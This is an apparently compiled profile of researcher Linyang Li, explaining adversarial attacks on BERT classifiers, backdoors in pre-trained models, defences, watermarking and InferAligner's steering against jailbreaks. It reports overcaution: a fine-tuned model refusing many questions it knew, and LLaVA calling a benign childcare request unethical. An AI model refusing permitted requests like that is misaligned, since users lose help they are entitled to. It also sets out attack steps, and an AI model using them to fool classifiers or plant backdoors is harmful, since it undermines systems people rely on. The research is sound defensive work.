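# Linyang Li: a researcher's path from the robustness of text classifiers to the safety of large language models

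## Education, posts and collaborators

Linyang Li is a computer scientist working on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. Li is a research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory, the institute behind the Intern family of models, and is best known for BERT-Attack, a 2020 method for fooling programs that classify text. Li wrote the paper as a doctoral student at Fudan University in Shanghai. Papers Li later co-authored deal with defences against such attacks, the safety of chatbots and, most recently, training models to solve hard technical problems. The safety work includes InferAligner, a 2024 method for steering a model away from harmful answers as it runs.

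Most of this work starts from a pre-trained language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text before it is adapted to particular tasks. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by predicting masked (hidden) words from the rest of a passage. In the years before chatbots, researchers widely used BERT to classify text, for instance to sort film reviews into favourable and hostile ones, by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of data for one purpose. A large language model, or LLM, is a pre-trained model with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that generates text and can follow instructions.

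An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misjudge it, though a human reader would judge it as before. For example, a classifier may mistake a negative film review for a positive one after one adjective is replaced with a near-synonym. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs change, whether by chance or on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in the model itself, causing it to make mistakes when a chosen signal, such as a rare word, appears in the input.

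Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend, a goal usually summarized as "helpful, honest and harmless". Research on both classifiers and chatbots uses the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that produce the output the attacker wants. That output is a wrong label from a classifier or an answer that a chatbot should have refused to give.

### Degrees and posts

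Li earned a bachelor's degree at Fudan University (September 2015 to June 2019) and stayed for a PhD in computer science (September 2019 to June 2024). Xipeng Qiu, a Fudan professor who works on language models, supervised the PhD.

Li began working with Qiu before the PhD. In October 2018, during the last year of Li's bachelor's degree, *U-Net* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2018) addressed a weakness in the reading-comprehension systems of the time, which picked out a stretch of a passage as the answer to a question even when the passage held no answer. One of the paper's examples pairs a text about conservation laws that "raised little opposition" with the question of which laws faced significant opposition. A system with this weakness would wrongly answer with the laws in the text.

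The U-Net model joins the question and the passage into a single sequence and puts a learned "universal node" between them to gather information from both. One part of the model marks the likely start and end of an answer, a second learns to point to the universal node when the passage contains no answer, and a third estimates whether the question is answerable. The model gives the first part's answer only if the third part's estimate indicates that the question is answerable. On SQuAD 2.0, a test set that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the model reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 72.6, though the paper's abstract gives 71.7. The paper appeared in the same month as BERT and still used older recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. Li was second of four authors, so readers can infer little from the paper about who had the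 idea.

During the PhD, Li also interned at Tencent AI Lab, a research arm of the Chinese internet company. *MarkBERT* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2022) has a footnote, attached only to Li's name, stating that the work was done during an internship there. *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) carries the same note, but its asterisk also marks equal contribution and appears beside the names of two authors with Tencent affiliations, so that note alone would be weak evidence. Neither paper dates the internship, but both came out in March 2022, so at least part of it took place before then.

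The two papers address the same problem. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and Chinese versions of BERT mostly read single characters, so they get no direct sign of where a word ends. MarkBERT inserts a marker at each word boundary and keeps the characters as they are, so a rare word needs no entry of its own in the vocabulary. During training, some words are replaced with synonyms or words that sound alike, and the model learns to use the marker after each word to detect whether that word was replaced. On recognising names in text, MarkBERT scored 96.1 on one standard test set and 82.7 on another, against 95.2 and 81.1 for a model that the same team trained on the same data without markers. An earlier method that uses a dictionary scored slightly higher on the second set, at 82.8. The gains on general language tasks were small. The paper describes MarkBERT as better than the unmarked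 model on all of them, but in the paper's own development results MarkBERT scored slightly lower on one, the classification of long app descriptions (60.68 against 60.85).

For the second paper, the team trained one model by hiding whole words, one by hiding single characters and one on a mixture, then had them repair sentences by learners of Chinese. With one character missing, the character-trained model's first guess was right 77.2% of the time and the word-trained model's 56.6%. With two missing, the word-trained model did better, at 42.9% to 36.7%. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, the models performed about the same. Though not security research, the work relies on the same ability of BERT as BERT-Attack, which uses the model's predictions for a given place in a sentence as candidate replacements for the word there. The internship also gave Li access to considerable computing power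 for a student in 2022. Dai and colleagues report training runs of about a week on 64 graphics processors.

Since finishing the doctorate, Li has held two posts at once, as a research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory and as a postdoctoral researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong with Dahua Lin, who also has a post at the laboratory. The move to the laboratory seems to have been gradual, because dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists Li as one of many co-authors on the March 2024 technical report for InternLM2, one of the laboratory's LLMs, three months before the PhD ended.

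*TL-GRPO* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 paper on training LLMs to tune electronic circuits, has the most recent statement of Linyang Li's affiliations. It lists Linyang Li second, after Peiji Li, and gives the laboratory and the Hong Kong university as Linyang Li's affiliations. Fudan, which is listed for several other authors, no longer appears beside Linyang Li's name. No later change of post has been found, and Linyang Li was still writing with Lin and other colleagues from the laboratory in a paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Linyang Li describes the current job as leading a small team on expert-level tasks that LLMs still fail to solve.

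### The people Li wrote with

Between 2020 and 2026, Li published 29 papers at the main computational-linguistics conferences and their workshops. The table lists the co-authors most important to Li's early and later work, and how many of the 29 papers each wrote with Li.

| Co-author | Joint papers | Years | Shared subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xipeng Qiu | 21 | 2020–2025 | Attacks and defences, dialogue, retrieval, LLM safety, code |
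| Qipeng Guo | 8 | 2020–2026 | BERT-Attack; later model design, long-text safety, training data, reasoning |
| Yunfan Shao | 7 | 2023–2025 | Measuring changes to text, role-playing models, training data, code |
| Pengyu Wang | 6 | 2023–2025 | Detecting AI-written text, watermarks, InferAligner, long-text safety |
| Demin Song | 4 | 2021–2025 | Backdoors, cleaning adversarial text; later code |
| Ruotian Ma | 4 | 2020–2022 | BERT-Attack, backdoors, extracting names and relations from text |

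Qiu, Li's supervisor, co-wrote nearly three quarters of the papers. Li has also written with Xuanjing Huang, Xiaoqing Zheng, Qi Zhang and Tao Gui, whom Fudan University lists alongside Qiu on the staff of its natural language processing group. Zheng and Huang matter most for the robustness work. Zheng co-wrote three papers with Li, Kai-Wei Chang and Cho-Jui Hsieh in 2021 and 2022 on defending classifiers against word swaps, and Huang co-wrote two of them. Qiu is not on Li's three conference papers of 2026 but is on the circuit-tuning paper from January of that year, so their collaboration had not ended.

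Some of Li's early co-authors moved away from security. Demin Song's first five works on dblp, from 2020 to 2023, cover adversarial text, backdoors and fine-tuning, all with Li as first author. Song's entries from 2024 onward include the InternLM2 report and work on models that write code. Song is now very probably at Shanghai AI Laboratory too. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists Song under the same affiliation number as two authors whose e-mail domain also appears on OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers* page, next to the name of a scientist at the laboratory. Guo, a co-author of BERT-Attack, also gave the laboratory as an affiliation in January 2026. So at least three people who worked on attacking classifiers at the start of the decade, including Li, ended up at an institute that builds large models.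 It is not clear where Ruotian Ma went after 2022.

In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last has often supervised it. Li is first author on five of the 29 papers, all published between 2020 and 2023 and all about attacks, defences, the measurement of robustness or watermarks. From 2024 on, Li is never first author but is second on several papers. This is consistent with a move from running experiments to guiding younger colleagues' experiments, but author order is a convention and cannot show who did what on any one paper.

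The joint-paper counts are also too low because they leave out preprints and papers from machine learning or general AI conferences. They miss, for example, a 2021 paper by Li and Qiu alone on training classifiers against small disturbances. For Li and Song, dblp lists three preprints and the InternLM2 report in addition to the four papers in the table.

### Namesakes, old biographies and public statements

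The dblp page for Linyang Li includes work by other people with the same name, so its total overstates Li's output. In November 2025 it listed 90 entries, among them studies of satellite navigation signals, a survival model for gastric cancer, the segmentation of remote-sensing images and a technique for imaging blood vessels in the gut. Judging by subject and co-authors, only two of its 15 journal articles belong to the Li who worked on BERT-Attack: the article on MOSS, a chatbot from Qiu's group, and a correction to it. The total is also inflated because many papers are listed twice, as a preprint and as a publication.

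A paper's subject does not always show which Linyang Li wrote it. Two 2021 papers on matching images with text are machine-learning research, but they share no co-author with the rest of Li's work. An October 2025 preprint on medical calculation by LLMs raises the same doubt. It is safest to leave such papers out unless an affiliation or a familiar co-author links them to Li. The link is good for the 2018 reading-comprehension paper, because Qiu is a co-author and Li's Fudan e-mail username ends in 15, the year Li entered the university. In the papers from the Tencent internship, the Fudan username ends in 19, the year the PhD began.

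Li's biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference presentations, is also out of date. It still introduces Li as a PhD student of Qiu's who works on "adversarial robustness studies in LLMs". The biography is undated, but the page lists papers from a conference held in November 2024, five months after the doctorate ended, so it is not evidence of a current post. The page also lists 14 "presentations", but Li may not have given all of them, because the site files each one under its authors and most have someone else as first author.

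Searches in English and Chinese turned up no interview, talk or essay in which Li discusses AI risk or governance. The only text found in Li's own voice is a few lines of self-description, which list robustness as the research focus during the PhD and the use of LLM reasoning in science after it. They include no opinion about where AI is heading or who should control it. Li's papers do contain such remarks, but they are jointly written. A 2023 paper on hiding watermarks in model weights, with Li first of six authors, opens with a warning about the abuse of LLMs. Authors use such openings to persuade reviewers that a problem matters, and nothing shows which of the six wrote this one or how strongly Li holds the view.

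## Experiments on attacking and defending text classifiers

Li's robustness research from 2020 to 2023 mostly concerns fine-tuned versions of BERT and closely related models, which LLMs have since overtaken.

### How BERT-Attack works

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used one copy of BERT to suggest replacement words that would fool another. The paper appeared at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, with Li as first of five authors and Qiu as last. Earlier attacks took replacement words from synonym dictionaries or from fixed word embeddings, which place similar words near each other. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), considers the same 50 nearest neighbours of a word in every sentence. Li's team expected BERT's suggestions to read more naturally because they depend on the context.

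The attacker in this set-up cannot look inside the classifier but can submit any text and read the score it gives each label. One of the paper's examples is a film review from IMDB. The reviewer is glad to have found an old film again, says they could watch it over and over, and ends with "i highly recommend it". The classifier correctly labels the review positive.

The attacker first hides each word of the review in turn and submits the result. The importance of a word *w* is *I*(*w*) = *o*(*S*) − *o*(*S*∖*w*), where *o* is the classifier's score for the correct label, *S* is the full review and *S*∖*w* is the review with *w* hidden. A large drop means the classifier relies heavily on that word, and the attacker sorts the words by the size of the drop.

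Next, the attacker feeds the review to an ordinary copy of BERT, which lists the most likely words for every position. The attacker leaves every word visible, so BERT has to process the review only once and its suggestions lean towards words of similar meaning. If the attacker hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well suggest "dog". The attacker then discards very common words such as "the" and, when the task is to judge sentiment, uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms.

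The attacker then starts with the most important word and tries the candidates one by one. If the label changes, the attack is over. Otherwise the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word. In the film review, replacing only "highly" with "inordinately" changed the classifier's label to negative.

For most data sets, Li and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test texts. Yelp and IMDB contain reviews, AG's News contains short news items on four subjects, and the fake-news set contains long articles. SNLI and MNLI contain pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For each of these two sets, the table gives two results, the first for altering the hypothesis and the second for altering the premise.

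| Data set | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
| Yelp | 157 | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| SNLI | 8 / 18 | 89.4% | 7.4% / 16.1% | 12.4% / 9.3% | 16 / 30 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 11 / 21 | 85.1% | 7.9% / 11.9% | 8.8% / 7.9% | 19 / 44 |
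| MNLI, new genres | 12 / 22 | 82.1% | 7.0% / 13.7% | 8.0% / 7.1% | 24 / 43 |

TextFooler lowered accuracy nearly as far as BERT-Attack, to 13.6% on IMDB and 6.6% on Yelp, and lowered it further on SNLI hypotheses, to 4.0%. BERT-Attack's main advantage was that it needed fewer than half as many queries on the reviews and changed about a third as many words on Yelp. On the four sets of longer texts, the small percentages of changed words amount to roughly six to ten words per text, so the film review with one changed word makes the attack look better than it typically was.

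Three people then scored 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two data sets for meaning and grammar, out of five. On IMDB the average score fell from 4.1 to 3.9 for meaning and from 3.9 to 3.7 for grammar. On MNLI it fell from 3.9 to 3.7 for meaning and from 4.0 to 3.6 for grammar. The judges also labelled the texts, and their accuracy fell only from 91% to 85% on IMDB but from 90% to 70% on MNLI. Many of the altered MNLI pairs evidently misled people too, so they were not true adversarial examples. Li and colleagues attribute the drop on MNLI to the words shared by the two sentences in a pair, which make substitutions confusing. One of their examples changes "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", which means something different.

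### Why a fast attack became a slow one

The paper also presents the attack as fast, taking 16.0 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 2,582 for an older method that evolves its changes over many generations. But TextAttack, an open-source library that many researchers use to run published attacks, warns users that its version of BERT-Attack is "super slow" and advises them to try fewer candidates.

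The warning gives no cause, but the two programs differ in at least one important way. TextAttack checks during the search whether each altered text is still similar enough to the original, using a separate model that turns texts into vectors. The BERT-Attack team applied this filter only after generating all the altered texts, according to correspondence with a BERT-Attack author that TextAttack's developers quote in the code.

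Rare words probably add to the delay. BERT splits them into pieces, and TextAttack builds every combination of the candidates for each piece before ranking the combinations with BERT. With 48 candidates per piece, a word of two pieces yields 2,304 combinations and a word of three yields 110,592. The 2020 paper describes the same procedure but reports that handling such words added less than two seconds per review, which suggests that the code Li's team timed cut the list short. OpenAttack, another library, scores at most 24 combinations per word. The claim that the attack needs little computation therefore holds for the program Li's team timed, but a library version of BERT-Attack may be considerably slower.

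### Whether the altered texts kept their meaning

The more serious dispute is about whether these attacks reveal a weakness in the classifier or merely give it bad text. It began with two other attacks, which replace words with synonyms. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that the changes often altered the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits on what counted as similar, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

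Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, extended the criticism to BERT-Attack. They showed crowdworkers individual substitutions, with and without the surrounding words, and asked on a seven-point scale whether each preserved the meaning. BERT-Attack's substitutions averaged 2.55 when the workers saw the context, and only 7% scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). TextFooler's averaged 3.47. These ratings are probably lower than those from 2020 largely because the workers were asked a different question. Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed word because, they argue, people who compare two long documents differing by a few words will tend to call them similar without looking closely.

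An attack usually changes several words and is valid only if every change is acceptable. If people accept a share *v* of single substitutions, the probability that they accept all *i* changes in an attack is about *v* to the power *i*. With *v* at 7%, the probability for two changes is about 0.5%. Averaging over the number of words the attacks changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of BERT-Attack's successes were valid. When they allowed only replacements above a minimum similarity to the original word, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 21% on AG's News and from 93% to 50% on Yelp.

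That estimate wrongly treats the substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues also ran TextAttack's version, which lists no filter for antonyms and uses a threshold of only 0.2 for the similarity of whole texts, compared with the 0.4 to 0.7 that Li's team used for data sets like IMDB. Some of the bad substitutions may therefore come from the library.

Chiang and Lee (2022) examined BERT's suggestions directly, so their evidence does not depend on those settings. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, they classified the 30 replacements BERT ranked most likely for words in news items. When BERT could see the original word, as it can in BERT-Attack, the 30 included on average 0.14 synonyms in the right sense, 0.58 synonyms in some other sense and 0.09 antonyms. About 28 were neither any of these nor other forms of the original word. The paper wrongly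 says that BERT-Attack hides the word, but the results are even worse when the word is hidden, with an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense. The test is strict, since a word can suit a sentence without being a dictionary synonym. Still, an attacker who picks the word from such a list that hurts the classifier most will often change the meaning.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people write adversarial examples to test whether valid attacks are possible at all. The participants produced a substantial number with substitutions that preserved the meaning, although these read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms. BERT-Attack was not among the algorithms tested. The result still counts against the strongest reading of Hauser and colleagues' title, because it shows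 that classifiers do fail on some fair rewordings.

Li's own team later came closer to the critics' view. In the BERT-Attack paper, they admitted that some candidates were antonyms or irrelevant words, but judged the candidates "all reasonable" because an automatic similarity score barely fell as the list grew. Two years later, in *Rebuild and Ensemble*, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) wrote that lists of around 50 candidates seriously harm the quality of the text, and recommended tighter limits for future attacks. The critics seem to have been right about most of the altered texts, so the success rates in the table above are best read as an upper limit on how often a fair rewording would fool BERT.

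### Backdoors, and a common test for defences

In 2021 Li was the first of six authors, including Song and Ma, of an EMNLP paper on backdoors. Its abstract appears on the page *Linyang Li* in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of the field's papers. According to the abstract, a developer who downloads a pre-trained model may receive weights that someone has tampered with, and the backdoor can survive the developer's fine-tuning. The defences of the time did not reliably remove it.

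The obvious defence against word substitution is to train the classifier on altered texts. In the BERT-Attack paper, this raised accuracy under attack on MNLI only from 7.9% to 23.1%. Other groups proposed many alternatives, but each tested its defence under its own conditions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested eleven defences against the same attacks in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. The first author is Zongyi Li, and Linyang Li is fourth of eight.

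The experiments limited the attacker in four ways. The altered text had to keep a minimum similarity to the original, and the attacker could try at most 50 candidates per word. It could change at most 30% of the words in AG's News and 10% in the longer IMDB reviews, and the number of queries could not exceed 50 times the length of the text. Without such limits, an attacker can change nearly everything, and no defence can be expected to work.

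Two further experiments show that test conditions can make a defence look stronger than it is. Some defences train on a list of synonyms, and their inventors had tested them against attackers using the same list. One of them, SAFER, kept 46.6% accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler when it shared the attacker's list, and 31.8% when it did not. A real defender cannot choose the attacker's synonyms, so the lower figure is more realistic. SAFER also classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. Combining them by a vote on the label instead of averaging their scores raised accuracy from 31.8% to 78.6%. According to Zongyi Li and colleagues, accuracy rose because changing one word barely affects the votes, which leaves the attacker with nothing to guide its search. They recommended averaging for future tests.

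Under common rules, the best defence also depended on the attack. On AG's News, an undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler and 27.2% under BERT-Attack. The team's own method, FreeLB++, reached 51.5% and 41.8%. During training, it adds larger numerical disturbances to the words' vectors than earlier methods allowed. RanMASK, a defence from the same circle at Fudan with Linyang Li as fourth of six authors, beat FreeLB++ against BERT-Attack with 49.5% but reached only 37.9% against TextFooler. FreeLB++ did best overall, but this result deserves some caution because the team that developed it also wrote the rules.

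### Masking and rebuilding a suspicious text

*Rebuild and Ensemble* instead cleans the text before classifying it. Li, Song and Qiu published a later version at ACL 2023, the field's largest conference, as *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, which is now also the preprint's title. Li is first author of both the 2022 version, which has five authors, and the 2023 version, which has three.

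The defence makes ten copies of each incoming text and, in each one, masks some words at random or inserts extra masks. A model then fills the masks with words that fit the context. Since the masks differ between copies, an adversarial word that remains in one may disappear from another, and even where it remains, the words around it have changed. The model classifies all ten rebuilt texts and averages the scores. Training combines mask filling with classification and adds disturbances to the words' vectors, so that the model learns to do both with damaged input. The defender does not need to know the attacker's synonyms.

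These are the 2022 results for BERT, as accuracy with and without the defence:

| Attack and candidates per word | IMDB, undefended | IMDB, defended | AG's News, undefended | AG's News, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.1% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| TextFooler, 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack, 12 | 18.5% | 76.7% | 34.3% | 49.7% |
| TextFooler, 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% | 19.4% | 34.9% |
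| BERT-Attack, 48 | 3.2% | 44.5% | 14.1% | 22.5% |

The defence lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary text and helps a great deal on long reviews when the attacker has few replacement words to choose from. It helps much less on short news items. Under the full BERT-Attack, the defended classifier labels 22.5% of them correctly, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four subjects.

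In a test on 100 reviews, with 12 candidates per word, the complete system kept 77% accuracy under BERT-Attack. Averaging over randomly masked copies, with no rebuilding or special training, kept 62%, and adding a standard BERT to rebuild the copies brought no gain (60%). The trained system without averaging kept 52%. This suggests that averaging provided much of the protection and that rebuilding helped only after the special training. Li and colleagues also found that using more copies did not help further, and suspected that a larger average gives the attacker a smoother score to follow. If so, the defence works partly by confusing the attacker's search, and an attacker might weaken it by repeating each query and averaging the answers.

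The defense rebuilds every text ten times and runs ten classifications, while an undefended classifier runs one. Li and colleagues call the extra computation "bearable" but give no timings.

*Rebuild and Ensemble* also illustrates the problem that the 2021 comparison was meant to solve. It reports a lead of about five points over FreeLB++ on IMDB, but its FreeLB++ figures are identical to those in the comparison, where the attacker worked under different limits. Li and Qiu's earlier training method shows how much such limits matter. Its accuracy on AG's News under BERT-Attack was 45.0% in the comparison but 8.5% in *Rebuild and Ensemble*, where the altered texts could differ much more from the originals.

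Others took up the idea of cleaning text. *MaskPure* (2024) refines the random masking, and *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) uses an LLM to do the cleaning. Li's remaining work in this area was on training and measurement. Two 2022 papers led by Jianhan Xu, with Li second and fourth of seven authors, tried disturbing the model's weights during training and giving some training examples more influence than others. In 2023 Li was first of five authors on *PerturbScore*, a method that learns to relate word changes to the numerical disturbances used in training, so that researchers can measure how strongly a rewording affects a model.

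### What the experiments can show about systems in use

BERT-Attack requires access to a classifier's scores and hundreds of queries about one text. A service that returns only a label gives an attacker much less information, as the effect of voting on SAFER suggests. An attacker could instead alter the text to fool a private model and then try it on the real one, but in the 2020 experiments this worked poorly for film reviews. When reviews were altered to fool one model, the others still classified 71% to 87% of them correctly. The attack transferred better for sentence pairs, where accuracy was between 43% and 60%.

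Researchers still use attacks of this kind, often on models not much larger than those of 2020. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies BERT-Attack and TextFooler to three models, the largest of which has 250 million parameters, a small fraction of an LLM's size. It also describes BERT-Attack as masking the chosen word, a step that Li's team deliberately avoided. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) tests a new defence on BERT and older types of network. Such studies are relevant to small classifiers that still sort reviews or news, but they reveal little about current chatbots.

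*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) is closer to current use. It applies attacks from OpenAttack to the task descriptions given to LLMs that write programs. The dispute over meaning is sharper here, because if a substituted word changes the task, a program that follows the new wording is correct, and counting it as a failure would make the model look weaker than it is.

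## Experiments on the safety of large language models

Unlike a classifier, which can go wrong only by choosing the wrong label, an LLM can write a fluent answer that is false or dangerous, and a reader may mistake it for a person's work. From 2023 on, Li and various co-authors therefore worked on getting models to admit ignorance and refuse harmful requests, and on identifying which model wrote a text.

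### Tracing and marking machine-written text

Li was first author of *Origin Tracing and Detecting of LLMs* (2023), which presents Sniffer, a tool designed to distinguish human from machine writing and identify the model that produced a text. Sniffer uses differences between LLMs, which the team found useful for tracing text to various open-source models. Tracing can identify more than one origin. For example, the paper traces the chatbot Alpaca to both ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA.

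*SeqXGPT* (2023), with Li as second author, presents a detector for machine-written sentences in documents that a person may have partly written. The detector did well on single sentences, whole documents, and texts unlike its training data. But each test document mixed only two sources, so the results may not hold for a draft that has passed through several models.

Li was again first author on *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (2023). Quantization rounds a model's weights so that they take up less memory. A change small enough to disappear in the rounding can therefore mark the full-precision model without altering the quantized one. The team showed that such marks are possible, but also that further pre-training removes them, so they offer weak protection against someone who has stolen the weights and can afford to train them. Other researchers were still working on the problem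 two years later, when *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) tested watermarks by fine-tuning the marked models for 15,000 steps.

### Teaching a model to say it does not know

Qiu's group had already included examples of honest answers in MOSS's training data. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) went further by fitting the training data to what one particular model could answer. Li was seventh of ten authors on the paper, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The January 2024 preprint, released two months before the InternLM2 report, lists Li under both Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

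The team asked Llama-2-7b-chat each question in the TriviaQA dataset ten times. If all ten responses contained the correct answer, the team labeled the question as known and paired it in the training set with one of the model's own correct answers. Otherwise, they labeled it as unknown and paired it with a fixed sentence admitting ignorance. By this definition, 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions were known.

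Before training, the model hardly ever admitted ignorance. The team compared a simple instruction to say "I don't know" with several kinds of training, and counted an outcome as truthful if the model either answered correctly or refused a question labelled unknown. These are four of the methods, with shares of all test questions:

| Method | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Truthful in total |
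|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the new set | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
| Scoring ten answers and keeping the best | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% |

Plain fine-tuning made the model too cautious. It refused about 43% of the questions labelled known, or 19.2% of all the questions. Training on pairs of answers corrected much of this, because a refusal was the rejected answer whenever the model knew the right one.

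The separate columns are more informative than the total, however, because the total favours models that refuse often. A question that the model gets right nine times out of ten still counts as unknown, so refusing it counts as truthful. A program that refused everything would score 55.0% on this test. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that the team used to see whether the behaviour carried over, it would score 75.4%, higher than the best trained model's 72.3%.

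It is also unclear how much the model relied on a sense of what it knew. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on datasets built from two other models' answers, its share of truthful responses fell from 74.8% to 69.0% and 61.9%. This fits the idea that the labels must match the model's own knowledge, but those datasets also contained more refusals, which alone would make the model refuse more often.

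### How InferAligner works

Developers often fine-tune a general model for one field, such as medicine, and the specialised model may then answer harmful requests. In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this without further training by using a signal from a model that already refuses such requests. Pengyu Wang, one of Li's regular co-authors, led the work. Li is listed third, among eight authors on the preprint and nine on the version published at EMNLP.

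The method works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a text. The team took 64 harmful instructions and 64 harmless questions, put each into the model's usual chat format and recorded the activations at the last token (a token is a word or part of one). For each layer, the safety direction is

*v* = (*h* − *k*) / ‖*h* − *k*‖

where *h* is the average activation for the harmful prompts, *k* is the average for the harmless ones and ‖*h* − *k*‖ is the length of the difference. Dividing by the length leaves a direction of length one.

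The team computed this direction twice. The version from the target model, written *s*, serves to detect harmful prompts. The version from the aligned model, written *θ*, serves to steer. For a new prompt with last-token activation *a*, a gate *g* decides whether to intervene:

*g* = 1 if *a* · *s* + *b* > 0, and otherwise *g* = 0

The product *a* · *s* measures how far the prompt lies along the harmful direction. The bias *b* is minus the average of that measure over the sample prompts, which puts the boundary between the two groups. The method then replaces each activation *x* in the chosen layers with

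*x* + *α* × *g* × *θ*

where *α* sets the strength. The gate reads only the last token of the prompt, but the shift applies at every token position. For models with seven billion parameters, the team shifted twelve middle layers and usually set *α* to 4.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose that in the target model the harmful prompts average (5, 5) and the harmless ones (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *s* = (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction the two averages score 7 and 2, with a midpoint of 4.5, so *b* = −4.5. A new prompt at (4, 4) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6. Adding *b* gives 1.1, which is above zero, so the gate opens.

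Suppose the averages in the aligned model are (6, 4) and (2, 1). The difference is (4, 3), so *θ* = (0.8, 0.6). With *α* = 4, the method adds (3.2, 2.4) and moves the prompt's activation from (4, 4) to (7.2, 6.4). Another prompt, with activation (3, 2), scores 3.4. Adding *b* gives −1.1, so the gate stays shut and the model runs unmodified.

In an aligned model, the activations that mark a request as harmful also lead to a refusal, so pushing a target model in the aligned model's "harmful" direction can make it safer. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the aligned model's direction instead, the answers became more harmful. Adding the target model's own direction did not reduce the attack success rate. Subtracting it lowered the rate but made the answers vague and sometimes irrelevant.

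### Results on specialised models and LLaVA

The team fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B separately for finance, medicine and mathematics, and took the steering direction from LLaMA2-Chat, Meta's aligned version of the same model. They tested the method on the harmful instructions left in AdvBench after the 64 samples were taken, and on 500 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label the answers, and its labels matched human ones 98.2% of the time on a sample of 120.

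Each cell in the table gives figures for the finance, medicine and mathematics models, in that order. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates, and accuracy is measured on tasks in each model's own field.

| Method | Plain harmful instructions | Jailbreaks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.4% / 31.6% / 36.8% | 48.2% / 21.4% / 42.2% | 92.9% / 42.7% / 39.0% |
| Fine-tuning LLaMA2-Chat instead | 0.7% / 0.2% / 0.7% | 1.0% / 1.4% / 2.6% | 93.7% / 40.6% / 36.8% |
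| Adding 100 safety examples | 0.7% / 0.0% / 0.2% | 13.4% / 0.6% / 14.0% | 92.9% / 40.1% / 36.7% |
| Self-Reminder prompt | 25.0% / 29.2% / 14.9% | 34.8% / 25.8% / 37.2% | 92.8% / 43.4% / 38.0% |
| Goal Priority prompt | 21.3% / 11.0% / 7.5% | 25.8% / 13.6% / 4.2% | 92.4% / 43.8% / 39.3% |
| InferAligner | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 92.9% / 42.7% / 39.0% |

InferAligner stopped nearly every attack and did not change accuracy. The next best method was to fine-tune the aligned chat model in the first place, which let through a few more attacks and lowered accuracy in medicine and mathematics by about two points. A developer who has not yet trained a specialised model might accept those results, but InferAligner is more useful to someone who already has one.

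The team also tried the method on LLaVA, a model derived from LLaMA2 that answers questions about images. They wrote 100 harmful requests that make sense only with a picture. Steered by LLaMA2-Chat, LLaVA refused all of them with almost no loss of speed. Here they measured harmfulness and speed but not LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary tasks. LLaVA's reasons for refusing were not always good. For example, when asked how to teach young children to use the objects in a picture, it replied that teaching children to use objects in pictures is unethical.

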